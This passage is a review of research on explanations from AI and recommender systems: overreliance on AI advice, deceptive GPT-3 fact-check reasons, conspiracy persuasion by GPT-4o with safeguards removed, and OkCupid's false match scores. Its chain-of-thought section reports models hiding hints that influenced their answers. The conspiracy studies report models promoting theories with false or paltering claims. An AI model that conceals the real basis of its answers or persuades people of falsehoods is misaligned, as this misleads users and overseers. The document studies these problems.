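The small mazes were a weak test of whether reasons reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only those that all six of their test solvers had got right, so there was little overreliance to reduce. The null result in medium mazes is a bigger problem for the theory, because tracing a line through a maze 25 squares a side should already be easier than solving it. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the saved effort to matter. The estimate leans towards a benefit, so the true effect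 could be modest rather than absent.

A larger limitation is that few real reasons expose a mistake as clearly as a line drawn through a maze wall. The route in a maze fully proves whether the suggestion is right, and checking it takes no knowledge of the subject. The text that lay people read about skin lesions was easier to read than a list of directions but much harder for them to check, so a reason can be easy to understand without making mistakes easier to find.

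### Laziness or a sensible saving of effort

In the mazes, the puzzles and the film questions, people relied less on wrong advice when accuracy was rewarded. This favours the idea that they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, since people who simply avoid effort should behave the same way whatever is at stake.

The film experiments give more direct evidence against laziness as the explanation. Writing "I don't know" was the easiest response, but participants with AI rarely used it. The unpaid participants in the third experiment consulted the AI on an average of 5.4 of the six questions and then typed an answer. Their confidence suggests that they believed what it told them. Participants overestimated the AI, and they would have lost less money if they had only wanted to finish quickly and had written "I don't know" instead.

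Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern when they combined their three puzzle experiments. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat less affected by whether the chatbot was right. Those who trusted AI more were more affected, and this difference was far larger. However, participants answered the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

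Skipping a check to save effort can be sensible and still go wrong, because the decision depends on an estimate of how often the adviser errs. Participants in the maze experiments could base that estimate on practice with the AI, in which they had seen it make mistakes and received feedback on every maze. The film participants had only their general experience of chatbots, which misled them about these six questions. Better pay gives people a motive to check, but no evidence that the adviser is unreliable.

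### Loan officers who would rather not know

In the maze experiments, using a reason takes effort but helps people get the answer right. A reason can also be unwelcome, which Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They were not professionals; Chan planned to recruit them from an online panel.

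According to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, participants chose between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, at an explanation of how it had assessed the risk. About 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% the explanation.

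Some participants earned more if the borrower repaid, while others were paid the same either way. Those with a stake in repayment looked at the prediction more often than the others and at the explanation less often, especially when they knew the explanation might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

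In the maze experiments, by contrast, people checked more carefully when a right answer paid better, but these participants could not earn more by reading the explanation. Suppose the low-risk borrower has a 90% chance of repaying, the high-risk borrower has a 70% chance, and the participant gets a $5 bonus if the loan is repaid. Choosing the high-risk borrower then costs the participant $1 on average. A participant who learns that the AI marked this borrower down for being a woman must either give up that dollar or knowingly profit from discrimination. Skipping the explanation lets participants take the AI's advice without facing that choice. Participants whose pay doesn't depend on repayment can override the AI without losing money, so they have less reason to avoid finding out.

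Chan calls this behaviour willful ignorance, and two results support that interpretation. Participants who saw that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override it, so those who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid the explanation. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. If people had skipped the explanation only to avoid the effort of reading it, that difference should have stayed about the same.

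The motive accounts for only part of the skipping, however. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the pay groups differed by 10 points, so most of those who skipped it would probably have done so even without a bonus at stake. They may have expected the explanation to be dull or thought it wouldn't change their decision.

A second experiment by Chan suggests that people are poor judges of when an explanation would change their decision. This time fairness was not in question, and participants only had to assess a borrower with a two-year gap in employment whom the AI had labelled high risk. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

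This news should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had based its label on the gap, participants now knew the label was probably too harsh. If it had based the label on something else, the warning was still valid. They could learn which only from the explanation. Yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. Perhaps they felt the certificate had settled the matter. When Chan guided participants through the argument for combining the two pieces of information, the amount rose by 23.7%.

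This is hard to explain as only a sensible way to save effort. People who undervalue a reason will skip it even when it is worth reading, and a higher bonus won't correct this unless they also see how the reason relates to what they already know. Prompting people to check recommendations may help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

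## False reasons from a chatbot: the news headline experiment

People who skip an explanation at least avoid being misled by it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how misleading explanations affect people who read them in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to judge news headlines with help from an AI fact-checker that was wrong about half the time.

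Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 11,780 ratings. After each rating, the AI labeled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. 289 participants saw only this label, while the other 300 also saw a reason one or two sentences long. Danry and colleagues call feedback honest if the label was right and deceptive if it was wrong. Everyone received both kinds, and nobody learned until the end that some of it was deceptive.

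GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it each headline and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". They checked the results for accuracy and logic and kept 28 headlines, 17 of them true, each with one honest and one deceptive reason. The regression results in the article imply these average ratings after the feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
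|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest label with reason | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive label with reason | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

The labels affected ratings more than the reasons did. A deceptive label alone left people barely able to tell true headlines from false ones, and adding a reason made them rate the false ones slightly higher. For true headlines, the deceptive label lowered ratings by 1.01 points, and the reason lowered them by a further 0.25. The article reports these effects as −1.72 and −0.72, but those figures are interaction terms in the regression, not drops in the rating.

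Honest reasons widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, while deceptive reasons narrowed it by 0.50. If people responded the same way to a more accurate fact-checker, its reasons would help them overall once the share of correct labels, *q*, exceeded about 69%, above which 0.22*q* is greater than 0.50(1 − *q*).

Reasons did not have this effect for every topic. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also had 610 people rate trivia statements, such as whether Monaco is the smallest country in the world. Deceptive labels raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, more than for headlines, and deceptive reasons added almost nothing (0.01). Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia and so need less persuading.

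### A villa in Ukraine

One false headline read "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine". The deceptive reason for calling it true, which Danry and colleagues reproduce in their list of materials, works in several steps:

1. It credits a report in the *Moscow Times*, a real newspaper.
2. It gives precise details: at least four bombs hit a named highway in June.
3. It says that the highway runs past a named village.
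4. It mentions, as if in passing, that Biden has a villa in that village.

The headline depends on the last step, which is false because Biden has never owned property in Ukraine. The villa appears as grammatical background, so a sceptical reader is more likely to wonder about the bombs. Someone who confirmed that bombs had fallen on the road would have learned nothing about a villa. Even if every step were true, the bombs would have fallen on a road near the village, not on the villa, and the reader still wouldn't know who dropped them.

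Danry and colleagues nevertheless class this reason as logically valid, because the verdict would follow if the reason were true. They class half of the deceptive reasons as invalid. One invalid reason was given in support of a false story that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The reason describes a bus tour with a different name. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary by the same group, describes invalid reasons as unrelated to the headline.

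Danry and colleagues found that deceptive feedback raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the reason was invalid. For true headlines, they detected no difference between valid and invalid reasons. They conclude that lessons in logic could help people resist deceptive AI.

The evidence for this is thin. Only 11 of the headlines were false, and just four of those had a valid deceptive reason. Each headline had a single deceptive reason, so comparing valid with invalid reasons also means comparing different stories. One invalid reason supported the story that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which many people would reject whatever the reason. A valid one supported the more believable story that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. According to the article, this analysis used only ratings made with reasons on the screen, but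 the published table counts all 11,780 ratings, nearly half of which came from people who saw only labels and so couldn't have been put off by bad logic.

### Room to change a belief

The article's title makes a further claim, that deceptive reasons change beliefs more than honest ones. Honest reasons moved ratings by an average of 0.39 points for false headlines and 0.54 for true ones, while deceptive reasons moved them by 0.68 and 0.94. (The published table labels these columns as headlines and trivia, but together they hold exactly the 6,000 headline ratings made with reasons, so the article's text, which says false and true headlines, is probably right.)

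Deceptive reasons may have a larger effect simply because ratings have more room to move in their direction. Someone who has correctly rated a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. If nearly all revisions went in the AI's direction, ratings before the feedback averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. People therefore already leaned the right way, particularly on false headlines, and honest feedback mostly confirmed what they already thought.

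The bare labels, which contained no argument, support this explanation. From the same starting points, honest labels moved ratings by roughly 0.3 points for false headlines and 0.35 for true ones, while deceptive labels moved them by 0.4 and 0.65.

To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the label, we can take the distance left to the end of the scale after the label's effect and calculate how much of it the reasons covered. Honest reasons covered about 10% of it for false headlines and 11% for true ones, while deceptive reasons covered about 10% and 16%. These estimates are rough, but they give little sign that the deceptive reasons were better arguments. The group's view has also changed, since the title of an earlier paper listed by MIT Media Lab calls deceptive explanations "just as convincing as honest" ones.

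A fairer test starts with people who are undecided. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and argued either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and started near the middle, so their ratings had similar room to rise or fall. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size could easily be chance. Misleading arguments therefore worked about as well as accurate ones.

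Danry and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive reasons persuade because they are novel and stir emotion, as false news does. People in the conspiracy experiment said they heard more new information from the model that promoted the theory than from the one that argued against it (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale), and they rated its arguments as stronger. But on average it shifted their beliefs no further than the other model did. Arguments against the theories also shifted more people by 40 points or more (16%, compared with 7% for arguments in favour).

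### Reflection, trust and claimed knowledge

Danry and colleagues also tested whether more reflective people were better at resisting deception. After the headlines, participants solved three puzzles from an extended Cognitive Reflection Test, the kind of puzzle Shaw and Nave used. Those who did well were not detectably less swayed by deceptive feedback, with or without reasons. But three puzzles are a crude measure of reflectiveness, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

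A deceptive label raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points more among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average than among people with average trust. Adding a reason did not change this difference. Distrust therefore gave some protection against the AI's labels but no extra protection against its reasons. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, participants reported their trust only afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether trust affected their responses or the task affected their trust.

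People who claimed to know more about a false headline's topic were more likely to be persuaded by a deceptive reason. Danry and colleagues suspect that these people were overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge of each topic after seeing the AI's feedback, so a detailed false reason could have made them feel well informed.

### Three ways a reason can mislead

The reason about the villa was false about the world. Reasons can also mislead in ways that an ordinary fact-check would miss.

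Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a bridge is about to close, as a headline claims, and adds that a friend thinks the story is made up. The bridge really will close, but the friend's opinion tips the chatbot into answering "no". It could give any of these reasons:

- **"The council has cancelled the repairs."** This is false about the world, and the council's records would expose it.
- **"The council's website doesn't mention a closure."** This may be true, but it is unfaithful because the friend's opinion produced the answer. Nobody can discover that by looking at the website.
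- **"The bridge passed its last full inspection."** This is true but selective, because engineers have found a crack since then. To see the problem, the user has to know what the chatbot left out.

All the reasons in the headline experiment were unfaithful, even the honest ones, because the researchers supplied each verdict and GPT-3 had to argue for it. The honest reason for rejecting the villa story, that Biden had never owned property in Ukraine, was accurate but played no part in producing the verdict. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by reasons that are false about the world, but not whether people can detect unfaithful ones.

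### Hints that models do not mention

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it looks like a record of the actual reason. To test whether it is, they plant a reason of their own and check whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again but add a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
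3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If it argues for C on other grounds, they count it as unfaithful.

The method grew out of work in 2023. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues with showing that models' written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact. Turpin's group planted biasing cues in the questions. Lanham's group cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, which should change the answer if the answer depends on the reasoning. The effect was much larger for some tasks than for others.

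In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then ran similar tests on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

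Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure for the same model. But Young's hints were more explicit and the criteria for an acknowledgement were broader, so these figures do not show that models became more faithful within a year. The overall figure also depended on the judging method. It was 69.7% with a language model as judge, and 82.6% with a second method that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

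How often models acknowledged an influential hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of those that offered an answer from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and only 35.5% of those that presented the answer as one the model had given in an earlier conversation. A user's offhand opinion is more like the professor's than like the stolen key, so the hints most likely to arise in ordinary conversation may also be among those that models acknowledge least often.

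Most people read a chatbot's answer and not the chain of thought behind it. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have left out the hint only because they were short. Either way, a person who reads only the answer would usually not find out about the hint.

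The test can also count a model as unfaithful when the hint had no effect, because a model whose answer is uncertain may switch to the hinted one by chance and not mention the hint. Nor does acknowledging one planted hint show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Some researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes classifiers, called probes, that use this activity to predict whether the model used a hint. Once the model had finished its chain of thought, the probes predicted this better than another language model that read the whole text.

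### True claims that mislead

Selective reasons are harder to study because researchers can't detect them by counting false statements. Costello and colleagues came close to testing them in a further experiment with 818 people. They again had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories, but instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction.

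The instruction weakened arguments for the theories far more than arguments against them. Arguments in favour raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, while arguments against still lowered it by 11.0 points. This was partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In many of these, it started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory.

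Still, belief rose in the rest, and it rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot arguing that aircraft trails are a secret chemical programme could truthfully say that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, without mentioning that ordinary trails are condensed water.

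Requiring every statement to be true therefore reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, and it works only if the model follows the instruction. In a later experiment, the researchers explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 still mostly produced arguments against the theories, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them as instructed, and 41% to 89% of their claims in favour were false.

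### Sources, contradictions and skewed bar charts

Readers need some sign they can see for themselves that an answer may be wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for such signs by having people think aloud while they used a language model to answer factual questions. Supporting details, sources, and inconsistencies within the details seemed to affect whether people relied on the model's responses. The researchers then tested all three features in an experiment with 308 participants.

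Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as text did for lay people judging skin lesions. People relied less on wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its details were inconsistent. Contradictions are useful because readers can spot them without outside knowledge. If a chatbot says one river is longer than another but gives it a shorter length, at least one of those statements must be wrong. But the villa story contains no such contradiction, and better models presumably produce fewer of them, so fluent errors may become harder to notice.

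Sources let readers check an answer against something the model did not write, but a wrong answer with a plausible source often misled even the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study.

People may also notice an error because the answer isn't what they expected. In the 2026 article *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether explanations make people more likely to notice such errors. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Each CV came with an algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

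Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as grades and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When the score was too low, the researchers skewed the bars downward to match. In one case, the chart counted English skills against an applicant whose CV described fluent English. The researchers intended such mismatches to expose the error, and the chart and the CV were on the same page.

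Participants found the wrong scores more surprising, and their own ratings differed from those scores by an average of 27 points, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. But the charts did not increase their surprise. People who saw a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw none, and they felt they understood the algorithm better. For accurate scores, the charts made little difference to ratings. The researchers had predicted that explanations would help people detect errors. The opposite effect on ratings came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

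The error in the chart was almost as easy to check as a line through a maze wall, but participants had to look for it by comparing each bar with the CV. Anyone who didn't saw five bars that agreed with the score and could easily take them for five pieces of evidence.

Correcting a false reason afterwards can work well. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had heard the model argue for a conspiracy theory learned that it had misled them. In a second conversation, the model then rebutted its false claims. Participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, and the researchers knew which conversations had been misleading because they had written the instructions.

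## Altered match scores and "why you are seeing this": explanations in recommender systems

In July 2014, the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had misled ordinary users who, unlike the people in the chatbot experiments, had not agreed to take part in research. The site shows a "match percentage" for any two users, which serves as both a recommendation of whom to write to and the stated reason for it, compatibility. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes how the company showed pairs with a true score of 30% a score of 90%. Christian Rudder, OkCupid's president, wanted to know whether the score worked only because people believed in it.

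The score is simple enough to calculate by hand. Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* that users answer questions, indicate which answers they want from a partner and mark how much each question matters. An irrelevant question is worth 0 points, a slightly important one 1, a somewhat important one 10, a very important one 50 and a mandatory one 250. The share of Ana's points that Ben's answers earn measures how well Ben suits Ana. The site also calculates the share of Ben's points that Ana's answers earn, then takes the geometric mean of the two shares, which is the square root of their product. If Ben earns 80% of Ana's points but Ana earns only 20% of Ben's, their score is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, lower than the ordinary average of 50%. The site also lowers the score of pairs who have answered few questions in common.

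### The number on the screen and the match behind it

OkCupid then ran a fuller test with pairs whose true scores were 30%, 60% and 90%. It showed each pair one of those three numbers at random, so the number was wrong two-thirds of the time, as the sociologist Wade (2014), in *Does Homogamy Matter*, points out. The outcome was the chance that a first message led to an exchange of four messages, which the company counts as a conversation. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the results for the best and worst matches:

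| | Shown 30% | Shown 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| True match 90% | 16% | 20% |

Raising the displayed score from 30% to 90% added seven percentage points for bad matches and four for good ones, or 5.5 on average. Raising the true score by the same amount added six points when the displayed score was 30% and three when it was 90%, or 4.5 on average. The displayed score therefore mattered about as much as the true one. Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works as well as the truth. This is a fair reading of the results, which were 17% for bad matches displayed as 90% and 16% for good matches displayed as 30%.

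These percentages cover only people who had already sent a first message, and the displayed score also affected who sent one. Malysz reports that the chance of a first message between 30% matches was 14.2% when they saw their true score and 16.9% when they saw 90%. Among 1,000 such pairs, the false score would roughly double the number of conversations, from about 14 (from 142 first messages) to about 29 (from 169).

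Wade finds the result interesting because users could read each other's profiles and answers, so a bad match should not have been hard to discover. But another experiment in Rudder's post suggests that few people read them. When OkCupid hid the text of some profiles, users' ratings of those profiles hardly changed, and Rudder estimates that the text accounts for less than 10% of what people think of someone.

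Users also had good reason to believe the score, because it normally predicted who would get along. Someone who had enjoyed earlier 90% matches may blame a dull first reply on a bad day and write again. Four messages are too few to distinguish such patience from liking. The test therefore supports Rudder's claim that people who are told they match act as if they do, but not the further claim that they come to like each other.

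### Five hundred senders

Rudder did not publish the group sizes or a margin of error. Good Morning America's *OkCupid Experimented on Users, Then Blogged About It* reports that he did not immediately reply to questions about the size and length of the tests. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder mentioned "five-hundred or so people who sent messages".

If that figure covers the whole grid and the senders were spread evenly over its nine combinations of true and displayed scores, each combination had about 55 of them. The gap between 10% and 17% would then have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance could easily produce it. Even if all 500 belonged to the four combinations in the table, the average effect of the displayed score would be 5.5 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is not significant at the usual threshold. The effect of the true match would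 be even less certain. OkCupid's grid plausibly illustrates the power of suggestion, but these numbers can't show which of the two effects is larger.

### Consent

OkCupid's user agreement allowed the company to use personal data for research, but accepting those terms is different from agreeing to see false scores. Prindle Institute's *Social Media Experiments* notes that the company never asked for informed consent. OkCupid sent users the correct scores afterwards.

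Rudder told WNYC Studios that the company had not considered letting people opt in, because people who know what researchers are studying behave differently. It had not thought of consulting an ethicist either. Rudder's main defence was that a dating site has to test its algorithm against nonsense. If the algorithm were worse than random, the site would be harming all its users without knowing it.

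The interviewer Alex Goldman suggested asking 500 users whether they would join an experiment that the company would explain only afterwards. This would have kept most of the surprise. The company could also have tested the algorithm without lying to anyone, by hiding the score from some pairs and seeing whether the good matches still talked more. A false score is necessary only for testing whether believing in a match helps to create one.

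Goldman also worried that a false 90% could hide a disagreement over one of the site's questions, which asks whether anyone is ever obligated to have sex. Rudder replied that this was one question among thousands and that the worst likely outcome was a stale conversation. But users can mark a question as mandatory, which gives it as much weight as 25 somewhat important ones, and the false score overrode that choice too.

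### "People like you chose this"

OkCupid asks people what they want, but most recommender systems infer it from what people have watched, bought, clicked or rated. The classic technique, collaborative filtering, predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of many others. To predict Ana's rating of a film, the simplest version finds users whose past ratings rise and fall with hers and averages their ratings of the film, giving the most similar users the most weight.

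For a program like this, "people like you enjoyed this film" is close to a faithful explanation, but Ana may misread it. "Like you" means only that these people rated the same films similarly. They could differ from Ana in every other way, including age and country.

Matrix factorisation, a later form of collaborative filtering, gives every user and every film a short list of numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. It then uses these numbers to predict a rating, without looking up similar people. Ana's list might be (0.9, −0.2) and the film's (1.5, 0.5). If the average rating on the site is 3.2 stars, the prediction is 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 4.45.

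Nobody chose what these numbers stand for. An engineer may notice that films with a high first number tend to be slow dramas, but that is an interpretation of the result, and the second number may not fit any description. Other users' ratings did help to set the numbers, so "people like you" is partly true, but it leaves out how the program weighed those ratings and what would have changed Ana's prediction. A large platform may also combine several predictions, such as whether Ana will click on the film and whether she will finish it, and then adjust its recommendations to add variety or include something a sponsor has paid to promote.

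Designers who want a readable reason therefore often produce it separately. Their software might pick a film that Ana rated highly and display its title after "because you liked". As with the text about skin lesions, the recommendation comes first and another process then finds a reason to give for it.

Wang, Li and Chen, in *The Blessing of Reasoning*, reverse this order. They have a language model write reasons why a user might like a product and reasons why the user might not, then feed both into the recommender along with its other data. This improved predictions by 3% to 14% in tests on three sets of real recommendation data. The reasons therefore help produce the recommendation, but they don't fully explain it, because the system converts the text into numbers and combines them with everything else it has stored about the user and the product. A user who reads a sensible reason cannot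 tell how much it affected the recommendation.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Before OkCupid's test changed how people acted toward strangers, an older experiment had changed what people reported about films they had already seen. In *Is seeing believing* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues studied whether a recommender's predictions influence the opinions it collects from users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota.

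innovations report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes the experiments. In one, users rated films for a second time while looking at a "prediction" that sometimes differed from their own earlier rating. Most were fairly consistent, but when they changed a rating they tended to move it towards the false prediction, in some cases from positive to negative or the reverse. In another, users rated films they had not rated before. Some saw predictions that the researchers had skewed up or down, while a control group saw accurate ones. Ratings again leaned towards whatever number was on the screen.

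The users may not have changed their minds about the films. Someone torn between three stars and four could use the prediction to decide, and someone who saw a film years ago might reasonably treat the prediction as a reminder. Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

A system that learns from ratings is affected in the same way whatever people's motive for moving their ratings towards its predictions. If they move them 30% of the way, a prediction that is one star too high will be only 0.7 stars above their ratings. A company that judges its predictions against those ratings will therefore underestimate its errors by 30%.

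Mistakes also last longer when viewers shift their ratings towards the prediction. Suppose a studio plants ten fake ratings that put its film two stars above viewers' real opinion of it, and the site predicts the average of all ratings so far. If the next 90 viewers ignore the prediction, the error falls to 0.2 stars, but if their ratings move 30% of the way towards it, an error of about 0.4 stars remains.

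OkCupid faced the same problem. When a recommender shows people its predictions, it creates some of the evidence for its own accuracy. Rudder writes that, by OkCupid's internal measures, the match percentage predicted relationships very well. But in normal operation every pair sees its true score, so the company would compare the 10% of bad matches who talk with the 20% of good ones and credit the algorithm with the whole difference. In the grid, when the displayed score is held constant, only three to six of those ten points come from the match itself.

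### Getting a book accepted and predicting whether someone will like it

A 90% score on a bad match is an effective way to get people to write, but it misleads them if the aim is to help them find someone they will like. Early research on explanations in recommender systems mostly aimed to get people to act on recommendations. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed MovieLens users 21 kinds of explanation for a film recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of the ratings given by similar users did best.

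Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, objected to this measure in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005). They called its aim promotion and argued that an explanation should serve satisfaction, by helping people judge accurately how much they will like an item. Their test, which used books, had three steps:

1. The program chooses a book and shows the person only the explanation, without the title or author.
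2. The person rates the book on the strength of the explanation.
3. The person finds out about the book itself and rates it again.

A good explanation leads people to give a book the same rating after reading the explanation as after examining the book. If they give it four stars after the explanation and three after examining the book, the explanation oversold it by one star. The two ratings also have to rise and fall together, because an explanation that led everyone to give every book three stars might produce an average difference of zero without helping anyone to choose.

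By this standard, the bar chart of similar users' ratings did badly because it made readers overestimate the books. Readers judged more accurately when the explanation listed words from the book's description that matched their tastes, or showed which of their own past ratings had most influenced the recommendation. Unlike the chart, these explanations gave readers specific reasons they could disagree with. For example, a reader who sees that a recommendation rests on their high rating of one cookery book can discount it.

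Reading a whole book takes too long for an experiment, so Bilgic and Mooney's participants looked at the book's Amazon page instead. This weakens the test because their second rating was also a forecast, although one made with better information.

A shop or streaming service could run a version of this test cheaply, since it already records what people return, abandon or rate poorly. It has less incentive to act on the result if it earns money when people accept an item and loses little when the item disappoints them.

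### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a different reason for every user and item. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) tested this with 759 Americans in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*. Participants marked which films on a list they had seen, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended one they had not. Some saw no explanation, some saw a generic one about the film's plot and cast, and some saw a contextualised one that linked the film to those they had marked.

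The contextualised explanations made people more willing to watch the film, especially if they already trusted the system. In follow-up interviews with 30 users, references to earlier films seemed helpful, but too much detail felt redundant.

In Bilgic and Mooney's terms, this is evidence about promotion. Feng and colleagues did ask whether the text helped people judge how much they would like the film, but people answered before watching it, and a persuasive text can make people feel well informed even when they are not. The system also recorded only which films people had seen, not whether they had enjoyed them. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to highlight how the new film would appeal to someone with that history, so it could recommend a film because it resembled one the user had hated.

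The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, some for answering too fast or for failing an attention check later in the survey. If a long explanation made people more or less likely to fail these checks, the three groups would no longer be fully comparable.

Another 2026 experiment used explanations openly as a means of steering people. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had 529 participants choose instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Each item came with an explanation by a language model in one of four versions:

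- how the item fitted the person's preferences, with no mention of sustainability
- the same, with plain facts about its sustainability
- those facts in a framing meant to make them more compelling
- those facts with an appeal to what other people choose

Plain facts left choices essentially unchanged. People chose a sustainable option 69% of the time with the framed version and 67% of the time with the appeal to other people, both significantly more often than when sustainability wasn't mentioned. This held for coffee, which people buy without much thought, and for hotels, which they consider more carefully.

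People's opinions of the explanations followed a different pattern. Those opinions improved when plain facts alone were added, so satisfaction was as poor a guide here as it was with the pension explanations.

The researchers argue that the method respects autonomy because everyone keeps the same options. They also checked the explanations against the facts about each item. But the system had picked the items to fit people's preferences, so the sentences about sustainability did not explain its recommendations. A hotel guest who reads accurate statements about solar panels under "why we recommend this" may wrongly believe that the system ranked hotels by their environmental record.

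Many people share the aim of encouraging sustainable choices, and Halimeh and colleagues found no loss of satisfaction with the choices made. People who are satisfied with their choice may still dislike the coffee, though. The technique is also not specific to sustainability, so a shop could give its language model the same instructions for whichever products earn it the most. As with the truthful arguments for conspiracy theories, requiring accuracy would not remove the influence, because the wording swayed people when the facts alone did not.

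### One true reason out of several

Advertisers pay to reach particular people, so there is an unusually definite reason why someone sees a given advertisement. Each advertisement on Facebook links to a notice headed "Why am I seeing this?". In 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues published an audit of these notices, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They collected notices from volunteers' browsers and also bought advertisements aimed at those volunteers. Because they had chosen the targeting for these advertisements, they could compare it with the notices that appeared.

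The notices were often incomplete. They revealed at most one of the attributes the researchers had used to select the audience, and it tended to be one that many users shared. An advertiser targeting people interested in diabetes treatment could exploit this by adding a condition that almost everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a phone. The notice might then mention only phone use, which would be true but would hide the interest in diabetes treatment. Some notices were more directly misleading because they suggested attributes the advertiser had never specified.

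Facebook has since expanded the notices. In 2019 it began to show more of the interests and categories behind an advertisement, and in 2023 its parent company, Meta, added information on how its machine-learning models use people's activity on and off its apps to select advertisements for them.

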